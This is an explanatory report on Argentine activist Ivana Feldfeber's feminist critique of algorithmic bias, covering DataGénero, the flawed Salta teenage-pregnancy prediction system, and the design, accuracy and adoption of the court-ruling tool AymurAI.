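# Ivana Feldfeber's feminist critique of algorithmic bias and AI design

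## Who is Ivana Feldfeber and what does she mean by feminist AI?

Ivana Feldfeber is an Argentine data specialist and feminist activist who co-founded and directs DataGénero, a gender data observatory. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) systems reproduce inequalities of gender, class and region, and that communities and public bodies in Latin America should respond by building small tools that they control. She calls such tools feminist AI. Her team's example is AymurAI, an open-source program that anonymises court rulings and extracts data from them.

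### Career and the founding of DataGénero

Feldfeber came to data science from education. According to PyData's *Ivana Feldfeber*, a speaker biography from a 2021 programming conference, she holds two degrees in education and social pedagogy and worked as a data scientist at an online platform, where she studied the data from a social and educational point of view. Data.org's profile *Ivana Feldfeber* adds that she has taught programming and robotics since 2017 and holds a postgraduate diploma in data science and machine learning from the University of Córdoba in Argentina. At the 2021 conference, she gave a workshop on using Python to analyse data about gender-based violence.

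According to PyData, Feldfeber had been to many data conferences in Latin America and noticed that nobody there was talking about gender bias or feminism. This gave her the idea for an observatory, and she set up DataGénero with a group of scientists and activists from several countries. One co-founder, Yasmín Quiroga, is a lawyer and the secretary of a criminal court in Buenos Aires, according to DataGénero's team page. The group describes itself as the first gender data observatory in Latin America.

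Some accounts date DataGénero's founding to 2020 and others to 2021. The earlier date fits better with what the founders have said. Vergara (2024), in *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024*, quotes Feldfeber as saying that the group began to press for a responsible and feminist AI in 2020. DataGénero's (2022) review of its year contrasts 2022 with the group's "previous two years", which the pandemic had dominated. The group was therefore active in 2020, and the 2021 date may refer to a more formal launch, though that is a guess.

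DataGénero advises governments and organisations, trains people, translates texts into Spanish and builds software for collecting data. In 2022 it taught a semester-long course on data and gender in the political science degree at the University of Buenos Aires, and it worked on manuals about using data and AI with attention to gender for Argentina's Chamber of Deputies and the Buenos Aires city government. In April 2025 Feldfeber told the Open Knowledge Foundation, an open-data non-profit, that four women worked at DataGénero full time and about ten other people worked on particular projects. A board decides on every new project or alliance.

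Outside the observatory, she was a research fellow and team leader at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, where she analysed the AI policies of Latin American governments. She also spoke as a specialist at the 68th session of the United Nations Commission on the Status of Women.

The observatory's stated aims go beyond better statistics. In *About us*, DataGénero says it wants to change the "extractivist and capitalist logics" of data production. The term "extractivism" comes from Latin American debates about mining and farming, where it means taking raw materials from a region while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Applied to data, it implies that people supply the raw material and have little say over its use. This is DataGénero's collective language, but Feldfeber makes similar criticisms of large technology companies.

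### Data feminism

*Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Lauren Klein of Emory University, is the book that has most clearly shaped this work. Data feminism is an approach to studying who holds power in the making and use of data, and who is left out. It starts from the claim that power is unequal and that standard data science tends to reinforce the inequality while looking neutral. Its feminism is intersectional, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. On this view, sexism cannot be separated from racism, class and other kinds of disadvantage, because they combine in people's lives.

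The book has seven principles, which Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, restated for AI research:

- Examine power: ask which groups a system favours, which it harms and who profits.
- Challenge power: gather the data that institutions neglect, build alternatives, or refuse to build at all.
- Rethink binaries and hierarchies: question the categories used for counting people, starting with a gender field that has two values.
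- Elevate emotion and embodiment: treat lived experience as a source of knowledge.
- Embrace pluralism: combine many perspectives and give priority to local people and those whom the problem affects directly.
- Consider context: find out how data came about before drawing conclusions from them.
- Make labour visible: recognise and value all the work behind a system, including the labelling of data.

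They also proposed two possible additions for AI. The first is environmental impact, because data centres use a lot of water and electricity and poorer regions bear much of the damage from climate change. The second is consent, which covers both sexual deepfakes and training AI on people's writing and pictures without their knowledge.

Feldfeber helped translate the book into Spanish. DataGénero's team found it soon after publication, wrote to its authors on Twitter and offered to translate it, according to Agencia Presentes' *How to work with science and data from a feminist perspective* (2023). Feldfeber's colleague Mailén García coordinated the work. D'Ignazio met the team in Buenos Aires in February 2022, and they talked for more than four hours. In its note on that meeting, DataGénero says it always cites the book in its talks and courses. The Spanish version is free to read online.

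As a test, the translators also ran the whole book through an AI system. García said at the launch in April 2023 that the system always translated "the researcher" as masculine, and that it translated "they", when used for non-binary people, as "ellos", the masculine plural. The test gave the translators, who were already writing about gender bias in software, an example from their own work. The team had finished the translation by September 2022, so newer systems may do better.

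### The recommendations for the Inter-American Development Bank

Feldfeber describes her method most practically in a short post she wrote with García for the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, *La perspectiva de género en el mundo de los datos* ("The gender perspective in the world of data"). It probably dates from around 2021, since the bank's author page, *Ivana Feldfeber*, describes her as still completing the diploma in Córdoba. García had worked in municipal and provincial statistics, and the advice would suit a government office at least as well as a software company. The two recommend *Data Feminism* as further reading but don't go through its principles, so matching their advice to those principles, as this report does below, is an interpretation.

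They first argue that gender has to be part of a data project from planning the data collection through to analysis, charts and publication. They warn against raising the question only when someone trains an algorithm. If a police form has no field for the victim's gender, for example, no later adjustment to a model can restore the information.

They next call for continuous training, because both technology and gender studies change quickly. They say that people with this training usually produce more inclusive solutions, and that teams drawn from several disciplines are best. They offer this as a lesson from DataGénero's experience and don't compare trained and untrained teams. The claim is plausible, but it needs evidence more than any other in the piece because DataGénero sells or provides such training.

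The most concrete recommendation, on context, is that every dataset should come with metadata recording who created the data, how, when and why, and the definitions used. For example, two provinces may define gender-based violence differently, and an analyst who doesn't know this will mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in violence. This recommendation overlaps almost completely with the principle of considering context.

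Under the heading of responsibility and ethics, Feldfeber and García ask who is paying for a dataset and what the funder wants from it, which is close to examining power. They call for privacy and anonymisation. They also ask what the data are for, giving the example of a person running a course who wants to know every participant's gender. If the purpose is only to address people correctly, they point out, it is enough to ask which pronouns participants prefer, without recording their gender.

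DataGénero exists largely because of the gender data gap, the missing or poor data about women and LGBTIQ+ people that leaves their situation out of statistics, yet here its directors recommend collecting less. The two positions are compatible because the value of collecting data depends on its purpose. Feldfeber and García note that data can also be used to exclude, marginalise or criminalise a group, especially in small administrative areas (presumably because individuals are easier to pick out there). Klein and D'Ignazio call this problem the paradox of exposure, in which the people who would gain most from being counted are often those whom counting puts in most danger. But under the directors' rule, an organiser who recorded only pronouns could not later say with much confidence whether, for example, the course had failed to reach trans women. Someone has to decide in advance which questions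 will matter, and the recommendations give no procedure for that.

### From criticism to building

Feldfeber says her emphasis changed about a year after the observatory began. In 2020, she told Vergara, "our rhetoric was perhaps more critical than constructive." The group then received money to imagine an AI that fitted its principles, and that work led to AymurAI.

She dates that support to 2021. DataGénero reported in its review of 2022 that it learned of its selection at the beginning of that year, and its project page lists March 2022 as the start of the work. The review was written closer to the events, so early 2022 is the safer date for the grant. She may have been referring to the application, or she may have misremembered the year in an interview given three years later.

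She chose to build something because, as she told KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, there are many principles and guidelines for AI but few examples of how to develop it in a new way. This criticism also applies to her earlier recommendations for the bank, which were advice too. Other people can check a working program, and it can fail in ways that a list of principles cannot.

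In the 2025 conversation with the Open Knowledge Foundation, she still criticized technological solutionism, the belief that social problems can be solved mainly by building more technology, and said that human problems need human solutions. She also recalled advice from Vilas Dhar of the Patrick McGovern Foundation, a funder of AI projects, that people in an unequal fight must keep raising their hands to say that something is wrong. She added that they must also show that things can be done differently. Criticizing solutionism and building alternative tools are reasonably compatible as long as the tools are modest and somebody has a use for them.

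### What makes an AI system feminist

Feldfeber explains feminist AI mostly through conditions that a project has to meet, none of which is about women alone. In the interview with Vergara, "feminist" appears in a list with responsible, secure, ethical and "adapted to our contexts".

The first is need. Tools should come from real and specific needs of communities, she says, and should not "try to sell us things we don't need". The order matters because a company that has already built a model will look for places to use it. Klein and D'Ignazio describe an alternative. Activists across the Americas who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls, worked with D'Ignazio on software to find relevant news reports. They refused full automation, partly because no single definition of feminicide would fit every place and partly because they saw the recording itself as a way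 to honour the dead. The team built a tool that left that work to them, and human rights groups in many countries adopted it.

"Community" is a loose term in this condition. Feldfeber seems to use it for public institutions that serve a community as well as for the community itself. AymurAI's first partner was the criminal court where Quiroga, DataGénero's co-founder, is secretary. The court's staff had a need, and Quiroga was well placed to see it, but the staff are not the women whose cases appear in the rulings.

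Her condition about context is that AI should start from Latin American ways of thinking and not leave its users dependent on outsiders. She wants people to know where their data is and what is being done with it. This involves consent and is a step towards technological sovereignty, the ability of a community or state to run its own technology.

Her last condition is fair pay for everyone involved, including those who do labelling, moderation and final development. Labelling means marking up examples by hand so that a program can learn from them, and moderation means screening harmful material. Klein and D'Ignazio point to the workers in Kenya who screened potentially offensive responses for ChatGPT, and to companies' wider pattern of sending low-paid and sometimes traumatic work to poorer countries. DataGénero's *Our Projects* includes its translation of an essay by Timnit Gebru, Adrienne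 Williams and Milagros Miceli on the labour exploitation behind AI. The condition also applies to DataGénero as an employer. Its review of 2022 mentions a large team tagging documents for AymurAI and calls their task central, but does not give their pay.

These conditions draw on the principles of pluralism, context and labour listed in *Data Feminism*. The decision to build an alternative is a way of challenging power, another principle on the list, and the advice about pronouns touches on the one about binaries. In her advice to the bank and in these interviews, Feldfeber says little about emotion and embodiment or the environmental impact of AI, although she does say that more AI will not solve climate change.

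### The Feminist AI Research Network

AymurAI received its funding through the Feminist AI Research Network (f<A+I>r), of which Feldfeber is a member. The international network funds research, prototypes and pilots, and has a hub for Latin America and the Caribbean. DataGénero names the A+ Alliance, Women at the Table and the Tecnológico de Costa Rica, a public university, as AymurAI's backers. Paola Ricaurte, a professor at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, coordinates the network. According to TecScience, that university's science magazine, the network seeks to sustain a feminist research agenda "designed by and for women".

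Another project in the network is E.D.I.A., a tool made by Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina that lets people without programming skills test a language model for stereotypes. The user enters a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and the tool shows which one the model rates as more likely. In Chile, the Datos Protegidos foundation developed Sof+IA, a chatbot for people facing digital gender-based violence, which was still a prototype in 2024. The hub also supported a guide to feminist AI development by the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales. According to the organisation's *Feminist reflections for the development of Artificial Intelligence*, the guide opens with the question of whether anyone can develop AI "without reproducing logics of oppression". Members of the network met in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025. In November 2026, the Spanish newspaper El Salto presented their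 work in *Contra la lógica de Silicon Valley, inteligencia artificial feminista* (2026) as proof that communities can have tools designed by and for them.

The network's descriptions of feminist AI sometimes differ from Feldfeber's. Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues (2025), at the Tecnológico de Costa Rica, say that it aims to make AI "more effective" by putting principles of inclusion and equality at its core. A large company could easily accept that wording and keep selling the same product with better training data. Feldfeber's conditions would be harder for it to meet, because they also cover who asked for the system, who depends on whom once it is running, and what the data labellers earned.

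## How, in her account, do AI systems reproduce inequalities of gender, class and region?

Feldfeber argues that bias in AI begins with datasets that leave out or misdescribe some people. In her account, developers train models on these datasets, and banks and employers use the models to decide who gets a loan or a job. She adds that a few powerful people set the direction of the technology. She makes the arguments about datasets and decisions herself, but most of the technical detail about how one leads to the other comes from other researchers, as does most of the evidence about region.

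### From missing data to automated decisions

In their post for the Inter-American Development Bank, Feldfeber and García say that people who work with data must pay attention to gender if AI is to stop reproducing unequal power and the historical invisibility of women and LGBTIQ+ people. They name credit and hiring as decisions that organisations were already automating. If the algorithms repeat gender bias, they write, LGBTI+ people and cisgender women (women who are not trans) will stay at a disadvantage to cisgender men. They also expect bias and inequality to grow unless people change how they collect and process data. The post cites no study of a particular lender or employer and doesn't explain how a model acquires the bias.

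Two computational linguists at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, Luciana Benotti and Laura Alonso Alemany, explain that step. Alonso Alemany told the Córdoba newspaper La Voz that bias means systematic rather than random errors. Data from a racist or sexist society contain racist and sexist patterns, and a program that looks for patterns will find them. The newspaper's example is an old Amazon program for screening CVs, which rated women as poor candidates because the company had hired so few. Amazon's records could have had this effect even if they were complete and accurate, so filling the gender data gap would not be enough to prevent it.

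A model can also exaggerate the pattern. La Voz reports that an image program trained on photographs in which more women than men appeared in kitchens multiplied that bias. Suppose women appear in two thirds of the kitchen photographs. A program that has to guess the gender of a blurred figure in a kitchen will be right most often if it always answers "woman", which raises the share of women from two thirds to 100%. In lending, the pattern can also sustain itself, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

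Vergara says that AI models tend to reproduce and amplify gender, class and ethnic biases because of the data behind them. Feldfeber was interviewed for that publication, but the sentence summarises the views of several interviewees and is not her own statement.

### Region and the companies that set the pace

In calling for AI adapted to Latin America, Feldfeber assumes that existing systems fit the region badly. Benotti explained why in more detail to La Voz, saying that much of the training data reflects the Global North and that the Spanish data come mainly from Spain, although most Spanish speakers live elsewhere.

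Vergara describes an experiment in which journalism students at Diego Portales University in Chile spent three months generating more than 2,000 images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to see how it depicted Chile and Latin America. It produced pale young women in colourful costumes holding baskets of fruit, and bearded men in ponchos playing the guitar. It also merged the eight-pointed star of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people, with the five-pointed star of the Chilean flag. Vergara's account mentions no comparison with other regions, and DALL-E might well have stereotyped those too, for example by showing Bavarians in lederhosen. The merged star is therefore better evidence of limited data on the region than the ponchos are.

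Feldfeber told the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2025 that "very few people with a lot of power" set the pace of technology, and that their interests don't necessarily have to do with other people living better lives. Benotti connects this more directly to bias, saying that developers could remove biased material from training data by hand, much as they filter out pornography, but that the work is expensive and the large companies don't treat it as a priority. On this view, the companies' incentives explain why known biases remain, even if the biases began elsewhere.

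### The Salta pregnancy system

Feldfeber's main example of class bias comes from Salta, a province in northern Argentina. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) reports that 45.5% of people there live in poverty. The province's Ministry of Early Childhood worked with Microsoft on systems to predict which pupils would drop out of school and which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. When the Open Knowledge Foundation asked Feldfeber whether governments should understand technology, she cited the pregnancy system as an example of what happens when they don't. She said it relied on variables such as access to clean water or educational level, which she called "absurd and stigmatising". In her view, officials thought it was a simple solution that would let them avoid comprehensive sex education.

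The ministry and Microsoft presented the project at a company event in March 2018. In April the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the technology could foresee five or six years ahead, with names and addresses, "which girls are 86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". That same week, Congress began hearings on legalising abortion, which Urtubey opposed. *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* (Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider, 2023) reports that the ministry's technology coordinator, Pablo Abeleira, said the model's precision was close to 90% in a pilot. It is unclear whether the governor's 86% was the estimate for one girl or a score for the whole model. A model can be right in 86% of cases without any girl on its list having an 86% chance of pregnancy.

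The data came from surveys in low-income neighbourhoods of the provincial capital in 2016 and 2017. According to Balmaceda and colleagues, these covered just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. For minors, the interviewers obtained consent from the "head of family". Hagerty and colleagues list what the dataset recorded about each girl:

- her age, ethnicity, country of origin, neighbourhood and any disability
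- the number of people in her household and whether the bathroom had hot water
- whether the head of the household had dropped out of school
- whether she was pregnant or had ever been pregnant.

Feldfeber's description is therefore slightly off. The dataset recorded hot water, not clean water, and the schooling it recorded was that of the head of the household. These differences don't affect her point, because both fields indicate poverty. According to the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, a 2018 World Wide Web Foundation study counted up to 80 variables, so the ministry may also have used fields that the developer did not publish.

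The dataset had nothing on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence, or on boys or men. *Algorithms and inequalities* (Zuazo, 2018) says that the model replicated a prejudice that associates pregnancy with poverty and with certain ethnic groups. The choice of neighbourhoods contributed to this, since a survey of poor districts cannot find girls at risk in rich ones. Hagerty and colleagues say that Salta was not providing the comprehensive sex education that national law required. This fits Feldfeber's criticism but doesn't prove that officials wanted the algorithm as a substitute for sex education.

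### The critique from the University of Buenos Aires

The university's Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) examined a description of the method that Facundo Davancens, a Microsoft developer, had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. LIAA's critique, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), was already public in May 2018, when El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* ("Are algorithms useful for making public policy decisions?") quoted it, though some copies carry a later date. The critique identifies three problems.

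The first is in the test data. Far fewer girls in the survey had been pregnant than had not, so the developer balanced the two groups with SMOTE, a standard technique that creates artificial records only slightly different from real ones in the smaller group. The developer did this before randomly dividing the records into a training set and a test set, so a real record could land in the training set while its near-copies landed in the test set.

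LIAA gives the example of a 16-year-old in the El Milagro neighbourhood who has hot water and lives with four other people. A model that had memorised her record would easily "predict" the pregnancies of her near-copies, without having learned anything about girls outside its training data. The reported accuracy was therefore too high, and LIAA says nobody can know the true figure. The developer should have divided the data first and created artificial records only for the training set. Others had reported much the same error on the GitHub page.

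LIAA also doubts the answers in the survey, since many families hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret. *Not My AI* (2022), a study for the Feminist Internet Research Network (FIRN), quotes Luciana Ferrer of LIAA as saying that better-off girls could get a safe abortion even when it was illegal, while the subject was taboo in other parts of society. The data would then show more pregnancies in some social groups than in others, whatever the real numbers were. A correct test would not reveal this, because the test data would have the same gaps.

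The last problem is timing. The survey recorded a girl's circumstances and her pregnancy at the same moment, but predicting a pregnancy five or six years ahead requires data collected that long before it. LIAA says the system could at best tell whether a girl was pregnant or had been. The pregnancy might even have changed some of the data, since a baby, for example, adds a person to the household.

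Even the official false positive rate, which the Eticas Foundation gives as 15%, looks bad when applied to the whole population. In an invented example where 1,200 of 12,000 girls later become pregnant, the model would wrongly flag 15% of the other 10,800. That is 1,620 girls, more than the number who would become pregnant.

The province and Microsoft defended the project mainly by pointing to its purpose and novelty. Microsoft called it innovative and unique in the country, and Urtubey said using the available tools was just good sense. Officials said people gave their data voluntarily and storing it on a server abroad was legal. None of these statements addresses the near-copies in the test set. The World Wide Web Foundation asked the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's impact and explain its theory of teenage pregnancy. According to Hagerty and colleagues, the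 ministry did none of this.

### How a model can sort people by what it never sees

The published Salta dataset had a field for ethnicity but none for income. Access to hot water could serve as a proxy for income, meaning a variable that carries information about another. Deleting a sensitive field often fails to prevent discrimination because proxies for it remain in the data.

A lending example with invented numbers shows how this works. A bank has 1,000 loan applicants, half of them women. Of the 400 who are poor, 250 are women and 150 are men. Among the poor applicants, 80% have no clean water at home, compared with 10% of the others. The bank's model has no data on gender or income, but it was trained on old records in which people without clean water defaulted more often, so it rejects every applicant without clean water.

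| Group | Applicants | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Not poor | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Women | 500 | 225 | 45% |
| Men | 500 | 155 | 31% |

The model has sorted people by income almost as accurately as if it had their income data. It also refuses women more often than men, but only because more women are poor. If 20% of people without clean water would have defaulted, 304 of the 380 it refused would have repaid. Removing the water field might change little, since the applicant's neighbourhood could also indicate income.

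A proxy for poverty isn't always harmful. A ministry deciding where to open clinics, for example, could reasonably look for homes without hot water. Salta's government instead attached the prediction to named girls, and Balmaceda and colleagues say it never specified what it would do for them. The gender bias in Salta arose because the designers left men out, not because they used proxies.

### Testing current models

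The Salta model dates from 2017, and the Amazon program is also old. They show how bias can arise, but current language models would have to be tested separately to find out how much of it remains.

E.D.I.A., the paired-sentence tool that Benotti and Alonso Alemany helped to create, offers one way to test a language model for bias. The model assigns probabilities to words, which a program can combine into a score for a sentence such as "birth control is a women's issue" or its counterpart, "birth control is a men's issue". According to Vergara, an impartial model should rate neither sentence as more likely. The tool also maps words, placing those that the model treats as similar close together.

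The method benefits from letting local people write the pairs, since they can include stereotypes that a researcher in California would probably miss. A single pair proves little, though. The first sentence might score higher because "women's issue" is a common phrase, or because many writers quote the claim to reject it. A tester would need to count how often the stereotyped sentence scores higher across many pairs. Even then, the results wouldn't show whether a system makes biased decisions about loans. Vergara says that most queries in 2023 came from pupils aged 12 to 14 and concerned gender and health, and takes this to confirm the tool's efficiency. It shows that pupils used the tool, which is a good result for a teaching project, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

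Barrios (2026), in *Una aplicación de la Facultad de Ingeniería busca detectar los sesgos* ("An engineering faculty app seeks to detect biases"), reports on similar work in Uruguay, where researchers at the University of the Republic have made a game that lets the public check a language model for gender stereotypes. A game can show people examples of bias, but measuring bias requires putting a fixed set of questions to named models. An auditor could, for instance, submit the same CV under a man's and a woman's name, or ask the same question in Argentine and European Spanish. Such an audit might show no difference, or one that favours women.

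None of these examples gives a rate of gender, regional or Spanish-language bias for a model released in 2025 or 2026. They are better evidence for Feldfeber's account of how bias gets into a system than for any general claim about how biased current systems are.

### Would people decide more fairly?

People discriminate too, and a manager's prejudice is harder to inspect than a program. A tester can run the same CV through a model a thousand times, changing only the name, and the developer can then correct the model. The Salta case partly supports this objection, since LIAA found the testing error by reading the developer's published method. Ferrer told El Cronista that the work "was done badly" but could be done better with care. She added that the algorithm has to be public and that deciding what to do with its results is not trivial.

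Feldfeber can accept much of this. She leads a team that builds AI for courts, so she doesn't think automation is always worse than human judgement. But she could reply that measuring a fault is useless if nobody with power has a reason to fix it. LIAA's critique was public by May 2018, yet the programme ended only after the 2019 elections, when a new administration cut it along with several others. FIRN says other Argentine provinces and a part of Colombia adopted the system despite the criticism, although the Eticas Foundation describes them as still negotiating.

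Correcting a model's errors also doesn't change what it was designed to predict. Even an accurate ranking of girls by risk would have ignored the men involved. Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023) go further in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* ("Artificial intelligence and biases"), arguing that value-neutral AI is impossible in principle.

This reply doesn't show that the Salta model did worse than social workers would have, and without a record of its impact nobody can make that comparison. The objection is probably stronger for credit and hiring, where somebody has to choose among applicants with or without a computer. Salta didn't have to choose among girls, because it could have taught sex education to everyone.

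## How does AymurAI work, and what has it achieved?

AymurAI is a program that anonymises court rulings and extracts data from them. Feldfeber and her colleagues built it because Latin American courts hold little structured data on gender-based violence. In KTH's *When data makes a difference* (2025), she says the existing data often lacked even the victim's gender.

Feldfeber set out the plan for AymurAI in a 2022 technical report, *Feminisms in Artificial Intelligence*, with Yasmín Quiroga, Clarissa Guevara and Marianela Ciolfi Felice, a researcher at KTH. According to the abstract in A+ Alliance's *Data Género's paper has been selected to go to prototype*, they argued that courts are opaque about gender-based violence, so people mistrust them and report less of this violence. They proposed a semi-automated tool to help criminal courts in Argentina and Mexico open the data in their rulings.

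They worked with Quiroga's own court, Criminal Court No. 10 in Buenos Aires, which has had an open data policy since 2016. The court also publishes data on other violent crimes so that people can compare them. Its staff had been filling in the dataset by hand and had written a glossary of its fields, so AymurAI sped up work the court already did. A court without such a dataset would have to agree on the fields and find people to maintain them before the software was much use.

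### From a ruling to a row of data

Vergara describes four steps, illustrated here with an invented sentence: "On 4 May 2025 the court convicts Juan Pérez, an Argentine, of threatening Ana Gómez, his former partner and the mother of his two children, at 250 Luna Street on 12 February 2025."

First, a clerk selects the ruling and loads the file.

Second, the program looks for the items the dataset needs. It combines rules with named entity recognition, a language-processing method that finds and labels items such as names, places and dates. Rules work well for items with a fixed form, such as case numbers. People can describe a threat or a former partner in many ways, so a model has to learn to recognize these from examples. DataGénero reports that eight people tagged the training documents by hand, using 1,200 rulings from an Argentine criminal court.

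The model uses BETO, a Spanish version of the language model BERT, to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. A second network processes the sentence in both directions, and a final layer selects the most likely sequence of labels. In the example, the program might correctly label both dates, the nationality, the threat and the relationship, but fail to label the children.

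Third, the clerk checks the results. The *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026), from the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA, the judicial council of the city of Buenos Aires, explains the screen. The program's suggestions appear in light blue on the left, with a form on the right. The clerk can click on a suggestion to copy it into the form or type something else. In this example, she accepts the suggestions and adds that the couple have children.

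Fourth, she confirms the data and the program adds a row to the dataset: ruling on 4 May 2025, offence on 12 February 2025, Argentine, threats, former partner, children in common. The public version leaves out the names. With thousands of such rows, a researcher could count how often threats come from former partners who share children with the victim.

Some of the fields in AymurAI's database, such as the form of the violence and whether it was gender-based, require somebody to interpret the case. A+ Alliance, which funds AymurAI, says in a July 2023 post, *Aymur AI*, that judges decide which cases count as gender-based violence. *Latin American women drive change in AI algorithms* (2025), an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, describes AymurAI as sending exactly what it finds to a database, without interpretation. This is accurate enough for a date, but it leaves out the interpretation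 that the other fields depend on.

### Anonymisation and control of the data

The anonymiser replaces personal details with labels, so that "250 Luna Street" becomes "ADDRESS". The clerk can reject an unnecessary replacement, change a label everywhere at once, or select a passage the program missed. Missing a name is a more serious error than making an unnecessary replacement because it can expose a victim. Feldfeber told SciDev.Net that her team wants to keep victims' addresses from leaking and to prevent victims from being stigmatised at work or in their families.

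People can sometimes be identified even after their names and addresses are removed. A neighbour who remembers the police coming on 12 February might still recognise the couple from the date, the man's nationality and the two children. A court can reduce this risk by publishing only the month, but this makes the data somewhat less useful to researchers.

Feldfeber told KTH that the team needed an application that would keep sensitive data inside the court building and off the internet. According to AymurAI's code page, the program can run offline once installed, and a technician can transfer it to a closed network as a file.

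The 2026 manual describes a slightly different arrangement, in which staff open AymurAI on a virtual desktop and connect to a server at the judiciary's own web address. The rulings probably travel over the judiciary's network, so their safety depends on how well the judiciary protects that server. This still meets Feldfeber's other aim of keeping court data away from cloud services run by companies such as OpenAI, Meta or Amazon.

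The rulings used to train AymurAI remain private. In early 2024, the A+ Alliance said that everything else was open source and that the team had a synthetic dataset of invented but realistic records, which others could use to train a new model. The published extraction model was trained on the real rulings. In April 2025, AymurAI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offered an extraction model and an anonymisation model but no public dataset. Outsiders could therefore run the models but couldn't repeat the original test.

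### How accurate is the extraction?

The A+ Alliance claimed "great accuracy" in 2024 without giving a figure. DataGénero has published scores for the extraction model, and they vary widely by field.

Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have labelled that it found. If a set of rulings contains 100 names and the model labels 90 passages as names, 81 of them correctly, its precision is 81/90, or 0.90, and its recall is 81/100, or 0.81. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low.

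| Field | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Name | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aggressive phrases | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Relationship of accused and complainant | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Place of the offence | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Form of violence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gender-based violence | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Children in common | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
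| Age at the time of the offence | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Average of all 24 labels | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The model is very good at identifying names and dates of birth, and surprisingly good at identifying aggressive phrases. It is much weaker on several of the fields that matter most to the project. At these scores, the model would find 59 of every 100 passages that should carry the label for gender-based violence, and would wrongly apply that label to about 61 others.

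AymurAI also missed half of the mentions of gender, which is information Feldfeber had complained was missing. The clerk can usually fill in the gender field easily. Scores of exactly 1.00 and 0.50 might come from a handful of test examples, and DataGénero doesn't say how many it used.

The scores describe the model before the clerk's corrections, so the finished dataset should be more accurate, though how much more depends on how she works. If she reads the whole ruling, she will catch most omissions, but the program will save her only the typing. If she looks mainly at the blue text, she will save more time but miss more. To measure this, a court could have clerks fill in the form for the same 100 rulings with and without AymurAI, then compare the time and the errors. Feldfeber told KTH that the judiciary finds the app easy to use, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much time clerks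 save or how many errors they miss.

These figures also don't apply to the anonymiser, which is a separate model. If it had the same recall for names, 0.95, it would leave an average of two mentions visible in a ruling that mentions names 40 times, so a person has to check every document.

DataGénero warns that a model trained on one Argentine court's rulings may not work well in other legal systems. The published extraction model dates from January 2024. Later versions may be better, but the 2026 manual gives no scores. Costa Rican or Chilean institutions that want to use AymurAI for extraction should test it on their own documents first.

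### Who uses AymurAI?

Accounts of how widely AymurAI is used conflict, partly because some describe plans or pilots as if they were regular use. In its July 2023 post, the A+ Alliance said that all criminal courts in the city of Buenos Aires had a public database that AymurAI updated. But its early 2024 update said the tool was running only in Court No. 10 and listed persuading more courts to use it as a goal for the year. DataGénero's model page also mentions only Court No. 10. The 2023 post explains the tool through an example scenario, so it probably described the system the team hoped for.

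According to KTH, several criminal courts in Argentina and the prosecutor's office in Costa Rica were using AymurAI by May 2025. That August, the Ministerio Público Tutelar, a Buenos Aires body that defends the rights of children and of people who need support to exercise their legal capacity, approved a three-month pilot in one of its offices (*Resolución AGT N° 141/25*, 2025). Its agreement with DataGénero involved no payment on either side.

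Six weeks later, Pablo Casas presented AymurAI to the judicial council's AI committee. According to the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Acta de la reunión del 24 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), he said that the Ministerio and judiciaries in the provinces of Chubut, Entre Ríos and Misiones, and in Chile, were using the tool. But the Ministerio's representative told the same meeting that its attempts to automate processes had not advanced for budget reasons. The representative may have meant other projects, but the Ministerio's use of AymurAI was a pilot at most at that time.

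In November 2025, SciDev.Net reported that AymurAI included data from more than 10,000 rulings. Court No. 10 began publishing data years before the program existed, so staff may have entered some of that data by hand.

For 2026, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Aymurai*, a directory entry last modified in May, lists these users:

- Criminal Court No. 10 in Buenos Aires
- the federal court in Oberá, a town in Misiones
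- the Public Prosecutor's Office
- the judiciaries of Córdoba and Chubut provinces
- the Attorney General's Office of Costa Rica, probably the body that KTH calls the prosecutor's office.

Chile and Entre Ríos are not on the list, and none of these accounts mentions a user in Mexico, the second country in the 2022 plan.

The strongest evidence of adoption is the Buenos Aires manual, which the judicial council updated on 25 August 2026. It presents AymurAI as an approved tool, available on the judiciary's virtual desktops, and dates the approval to the September 2025 meeting. The minutes record the presentation but no decision to approve it, so formal approval may have come separately. AymurAI has gone beyond a prototype in one court, but the manual doesn't show how many staff use it. The manual directs staff who have problems to contact DataGénero by email or WhatsApp, so the judiciary still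 relies on a small organisation for support.

Courts that adopt AymurAI don't necessarily produce more data on gender-based violence. According to the manual, extraction and anonymisation are independent functions, so a court can anonymise every ruling without adding a row to any dataset. Casas introduced AymurAI to the committee as an anonymiser, and the directory describes it as one. In April 2025, Hugging Face showed about 2,100 downloads for the anonymiser and 420 for the extraction model. Anonymising helps courts publish their rulings, which is useful for open justice, but someone would still have to turn those rulings into statistics.

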